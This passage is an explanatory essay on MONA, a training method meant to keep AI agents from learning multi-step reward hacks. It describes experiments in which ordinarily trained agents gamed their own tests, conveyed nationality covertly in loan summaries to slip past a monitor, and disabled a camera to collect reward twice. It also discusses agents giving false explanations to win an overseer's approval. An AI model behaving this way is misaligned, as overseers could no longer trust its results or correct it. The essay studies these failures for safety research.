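Approval must be based on what the overseer expects when the agent acts, whereas an ordinary reward can depend on anything that happened, including the final result. In *MONA*, a blog post that shares the paper's short title, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah distinguish two sources of foresight. Foresight can come from the reward, because a person thought ahead when scoring, or from optimisation, because the algorithm passes later rewards back to earlier steps. The MONA method keeps only the first kind.

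This rules out several remedies for short-sighted judging. Monte Carlo estimates and hindsight labels both use what followed a step, so an early step can earn credit for setting up a result that only looks good. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of this problem by having a frozen model finish the task after each first step and using its result as the approval. The agent learned to steer the frozen model toward the undesired behaviour, even though it was still optimising a single step.

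They describe six ways to form the approval, ordered roughly from safest to least safe. The right-hand column shows how each one applies to the walk to the key.

| Source of the approval | The walk earns approval if |
|---|---|
| Overseer forecasts finishing the task personally | the overseer would know how to use the key |
| Overseer forecasts how useful the step is to the agent | the overseer sees what the key is for |
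| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | the predictor expects success, for whatever reason |
| Overseer finishes the task in a simulator | the overseer does use the key |
| Agent finishes the task in a simulator | the agent does use the key |
| Real outcome | the agent reaches the goal |

Methods further down the table depend less on anyone understanding the detour, so they let through more good detours but also more bad plans. Farquhar and colleagues expect the second method to be the right one in many cases, because judging a plan is usually easier than producing one. The prediction market is a doubtful case because traders may correctly predict a high score after noticing the cheating, and the overseer would then approve a step without knowing why it leads to a high score.

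The ban on showing the overseer consequences need not cover the very next state. In the discussion under the blog post, Rohin Shah recommends showing the overseer the immediate result of each action a computer-using agent takes, which would prevent many simple errors. In the corridor, the overseer would see the agent bounce off the door, but not what happens eleven steps later.

### Why a multi-step plan loses its reinforcement

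Farquhar and colleagues call a reward hack multi-step if at least two of its steps are jointly necessary for the high return and neither is enough alone. From this definition, the argument runs as follows:

1. The plan needs an early step whose benefit comes only later.
2. Ordinary training reinforces that step because the later reward counts toward it.
3. Under MONA, the later reward doesn't count toward it.
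4. The overseer doesn't approve the step for its part in the plan, either because they don't see the connection or because they see it and object.
5. Training therefore gives the agent no reason to take the step.

A necessary detour also depends on later reward, so the third premise removes the agent's usual incentive to take it. The agent learns to take it only if the overseer's approval replaces that reward. The overseer can block a bad plan without recognising it, by withholding approval from steps whose purpose they can't see. This makes the method attractive for agents that may find plans no person would think to look for.

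The first premise excludes hacks that fit in a single step, which MONA does not prevent. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' environments, the agent could still write code that recognised the test cases instead of solving the problem, and a penalty on long programs, rather than MONA, removed the incentive to do so. They argue that single-step hacks are easier to detect and usually do less harm, provided the designer keeps each step small enough to evaluate.

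The fourth premise can fail by accident. An early step of a bad plan may look useful for an innocent reason, and once the agent is in the new state, each remaining step may bring immediate reward. Farquhar and colleagues think this is unlikely for elaborate plans, but they offer no proof. The conclusion also covers only what training rewards. An agent might have acquired long-term goals in some other way, and could then choose a step that commits its later selves to them.

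### What the experiments tested

The paper compares ordinary reinforcement learning with MONA in each of three small environments where the researchers knew a multi-step hack was available.

In the first experiment, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Another model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how well they covered the problem. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct tests that were too easy and code that did little more than pass them. It earned a higher training reward than the MONA agent but did worse on separate, thorough tests. This pattern holds on average over ten runs of each method.

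In the second, the model summarised a loan application and then decided on it from the summary alone. The researchers made up the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time, and a monitor penalised summaries that alluded to nationality. The ordinary agent scored higher than it could have using cash flow alone, and it rarely triggered the monitor. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, its performance fell sharply, so its summaries must have been conveying nationality indirectly. The MONA agent scored about as well as it could without using nationality, and changing the nationality didn't affect its performance.

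Both methods received exactly the same scores in these two environments, but only one let the reward for the second step also reinforce the first. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of the shorter horizon well. It is weaker evidence about forecasting, because the first-step score was a narrow check on the tests or the summary, and nobody had to foresee why a step that looked worse would be useful later.

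The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a 4-by-4 grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the attempt when it detects a box going in, but an agent that first interferes with the camera can collect the reward twice. Here the researchers did use an explicit forecast, computed from a policy that already solved the task as intended. The agent behaved as intended with a horizon of one step, but increasingly learned the hack with longer horizons. When the researchers added noise to the forecast, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. With no forecast, it needed a longer horizon to learn the task, though it hacked less than with a very noisy forecast.

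In another experiment, MONA training started from a policy that always hacked. The policy unlearned the hack in about as many steps as it took to learn the intended behaviour from scratch. This is good evidence that the changed incentive matters, because the agent already knew the hack and so can't have avoided it by failing to discover it.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the published data and then replaced the exact forecast with a learned one. Two simple classifiers estimated how likely a step was to belong to intended behaviour and how likely it was to belong to a hack, and the approval was the difference between these estimates.

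| Training | Hacked | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that the original team released, not from new training runs. In the original paper, two of the three ordinary runs with this algorithm learned the hack, so 91.5 percent is probably not the average over all runs. The last row comes from a pilot that had mostly one run per setting and at most 3,072 training steps per run, compared with about a million steps in the original. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has no opportunity to hack. The result therefore doesn't show that learned approval is safe, but it suggests that getting a usable forecast is the hard part of the method.

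More recent work supports the worry behind MONA but doesn't test MONA itself. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned a set of classic safety puzzles into text. Language models earned high visible rewards while doing poorly on a hidden measure of safety, and training on the visible reward widened the gap. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to models settling on locally rewarding strategies before they discover safer ones. MONA still reinforces strategies that are rewarded immediately, so a shorter horizon wouldn't obviously help.

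### Good detours lost with the bad ones

An overseer who doesn't know what is in cell 0 has no reason to approve a walk there. The table shows whether training reinforces the walk, assuming that the agent explores enough to find out what the cell holds:

| What cell 0 holds | Ordinary training | MONA, overseer knows | MONA, overseer doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key | yes | yes | no |
| The scoring fault | yes | no | no |

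The last column shows both the advantage and the drawback of the method. If the overseer doesn't know about the key, the agent stays at the locked door, no matter how often it has stumbled on the key while exploring. Ordinary training would have found the route without anyone understanding it.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the drawback with AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. They say MONA would have had difficulty finding this move, if it could have found it at all. In Go, however, the rules define winning exactly, so a strange move that wins is a good move. When the score is only a rough measure of what people want, a strange strategy with a high score may be a discovery or a hack, and the overseer may be unable to tell which.

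A designer can try to recover lost detours by lengthening the horizon. Farquhar and colleagues describe a version that counts the rewards of the next few steps and adds the overseer's approval at the end. In the corridor, if the overseer thinks the door is open, walking to the key scores higher than walking to the door only when the horizon is at least 11 steps. If cell 0 holds the scoring fault, the agent needs four steps to get there and a fifth to record the false success, so a horizon of five is enough to reinforce the cheating, well short of the 11 needed to recover the detour to the key.

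That order depends on the task, and some hacks take longer than the detours that matter. In a modified Camera Dropbox, the more boxes the agent needed to block the camera, the longer the horizon could be before hacking appeared. But a designer who doesn't know what hacks exist can't know how long they take. A longer horizon also doesn't always bring better results. In a small decision problem from the paper, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91, because the second pursues a short-lived gain.

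Making each step larger has much the same effect as lengthening the horizon. If one step covers the whole trip to cell 0 and back to the goal, the immediate reward includes the success and any cheating along the way. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest step that the overseer can evaluate accurately, provided it is safely smaller than any step that could do unacceptable harm. In 2025 they advised against using MONA for the systems of the time. They thought better monitoring was enough while hacks were still detectable, and proposed MONA for when people could no longer rely on detecting them.

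### The debate on myopic training

In 2020, researchers had argued about such proposals on the AI Alignment Forum, an online discussion site. Critics objected that myopic training gives the hardest part of the work to the overseer. In ordinary training, someone only has to recognise a good result, and the algorithm works out which actions led to it. To train a Go program by approval, the overseer would have to understand the merit of each move before the program could learn it. Even with an everyday action such as sending an email, an ordinary trainer can wait for the reply before rewarding or penalising the agent, but an overseer who gives approval has to decide at once.

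Defenders replied that somebody has to predict how a long-term plan will turn out, because nobody can wait decades to find out before giving feedback. If the agent makes the prediction, people have to trust that it is pursuing what they consider good, and they don't yet know how to make sure of that. The overseer can also be a team, or a person assisted by AI systems, with far more time for each decision than the agent has.

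Another objection was that approval and reward are interchangeable. Let $M(s,a)$ be the overseer's approval of an action, including its immediate reward. Then the reward

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

makes $M$ the optimal value of each action for an agent with a long horizon. In the corridor, a well-informed overseer gives −12 to the first step left, and the best action from the next cell gets −11, so $R$ is −1, the usual penalty. An overseer who thinks the door is open gives −2 to pushing it. The agent stays in the same cell, where the best action still gets −2, so $R$ is 0 and pushing the door becomes free. The conversion carries over the overseer's mistake along with their knowledge.

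The algebra is right, but it assumes that the agent can't influence the feedback. In the programming experiment, the agent writes the tests that later grade it, and the two kinds of training produced different behaviour from the same scores. Defenders also pointed out that people write simple rewards rather than converting careful approval into rewards. A small error in a simple reward can make a long, harmful plan worthwhile, whereas a small error in approval usually causes only one step to be misjudged.

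Critics doubted that approval would stay harmless once it was good enough to train a capable agent. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to work propaganda into it. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to imagine how the book will continue. If they imagine it in enough detail, the propaganda may influence them too, but with less detail they may miss what would make the book good.

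The dispute is about whether an overseer can judge a step without predicting its consequences in detail. Defenders thought this plausible if the overseer, with assistance, is more capable than the agent. Critics saw no good way to do it for tasks that need new strategies. MONA's experiments don't settle this, because either the steps were easy to check or the researchers already had the solution.

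The two sides did agree that myopic training need not produce myopic thinking. If approval is a forecast of long-term usefulness, an agent may get better at earning it by reasoning about the long term. Some participants also considered a compromise in which the overseer watches the whole attempt and then scores each step separately. This gives the overseer more information, but if a plan has deceived them by the end, every step that led up to the deception can earn approval.

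### Explanations from the agent

If the agent has learned something the overseer doesn't know, it can tell them. An agent in the corridor could report that the door is locked and the key is in cell 0. Farquhar and colleagues let the agent explain an action before the overseer scores it, and Farquhar, Lindner and Shah suggest that novel strategies could win approval this way.

Adding an explanation to the step may not be enough. If the overseer believes the door is open, it gives a silent step right −4. If the agent steps left and explains why, the overseer corrects its forecast and gives −12. The honest explanation lowers the overseer's forecast for both steps, so an agent that maximises its score would step right and say nothing. The overseer can avoid this by comparing both steps after hearing the explanation. Left then scores −12 and right −14, so the agent takes the detour.

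False explanations are a more serious problem. The agent could claim that a tunnel leads from cell 3 to a cell two steps from the goal. An overseer who believed this would score the step left at −3, which is better than the −4 for going right. MONA removes the incentive to deceive the overseer now for a gain several steps later, but the agent still gains from anything that raises the overseer's approval of the current step. Farquhar and colleagues therefore warn that explanations can make single-step hacking more likely.

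The overseer can look for the tunnel, or for the key, before the agent moves. This doesn't break the rule against using outcomes, because the layout of the corridor isn't a consequence of the agent's action. The agent can therefore get a good detour approved by making claims the overseer can check, rather than only appealing to its own judgement.

For longer tasks, a commenter on the blog post proposed a debate in which two AI systems argue over which of two candidate steps is better and a human rater chooses. The rater should prefer several steps that each make sense over one leap they can't follow, even if the leap is correct. A judge model learns to imitate the rater, and its verdicts serve as the approval. The proposal assumes that the rater and the debaters together are hard to fool. The commenter expected that assumption to become less certain as the agents grow more capable and the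 records grow longer.

Another commenter worried that agents would learn steps that look impressive but achieve nothing. In reply, the MONA team noted that true performance rose during training in both language-model environments, so the agents were learning something useful. In the programming task, though, the agent had instructions to be a bad programmer and the overseer did not. The paper doesn't include a comparison with an overseer that chooses the actions itself, which would show how much the trained agent adds.
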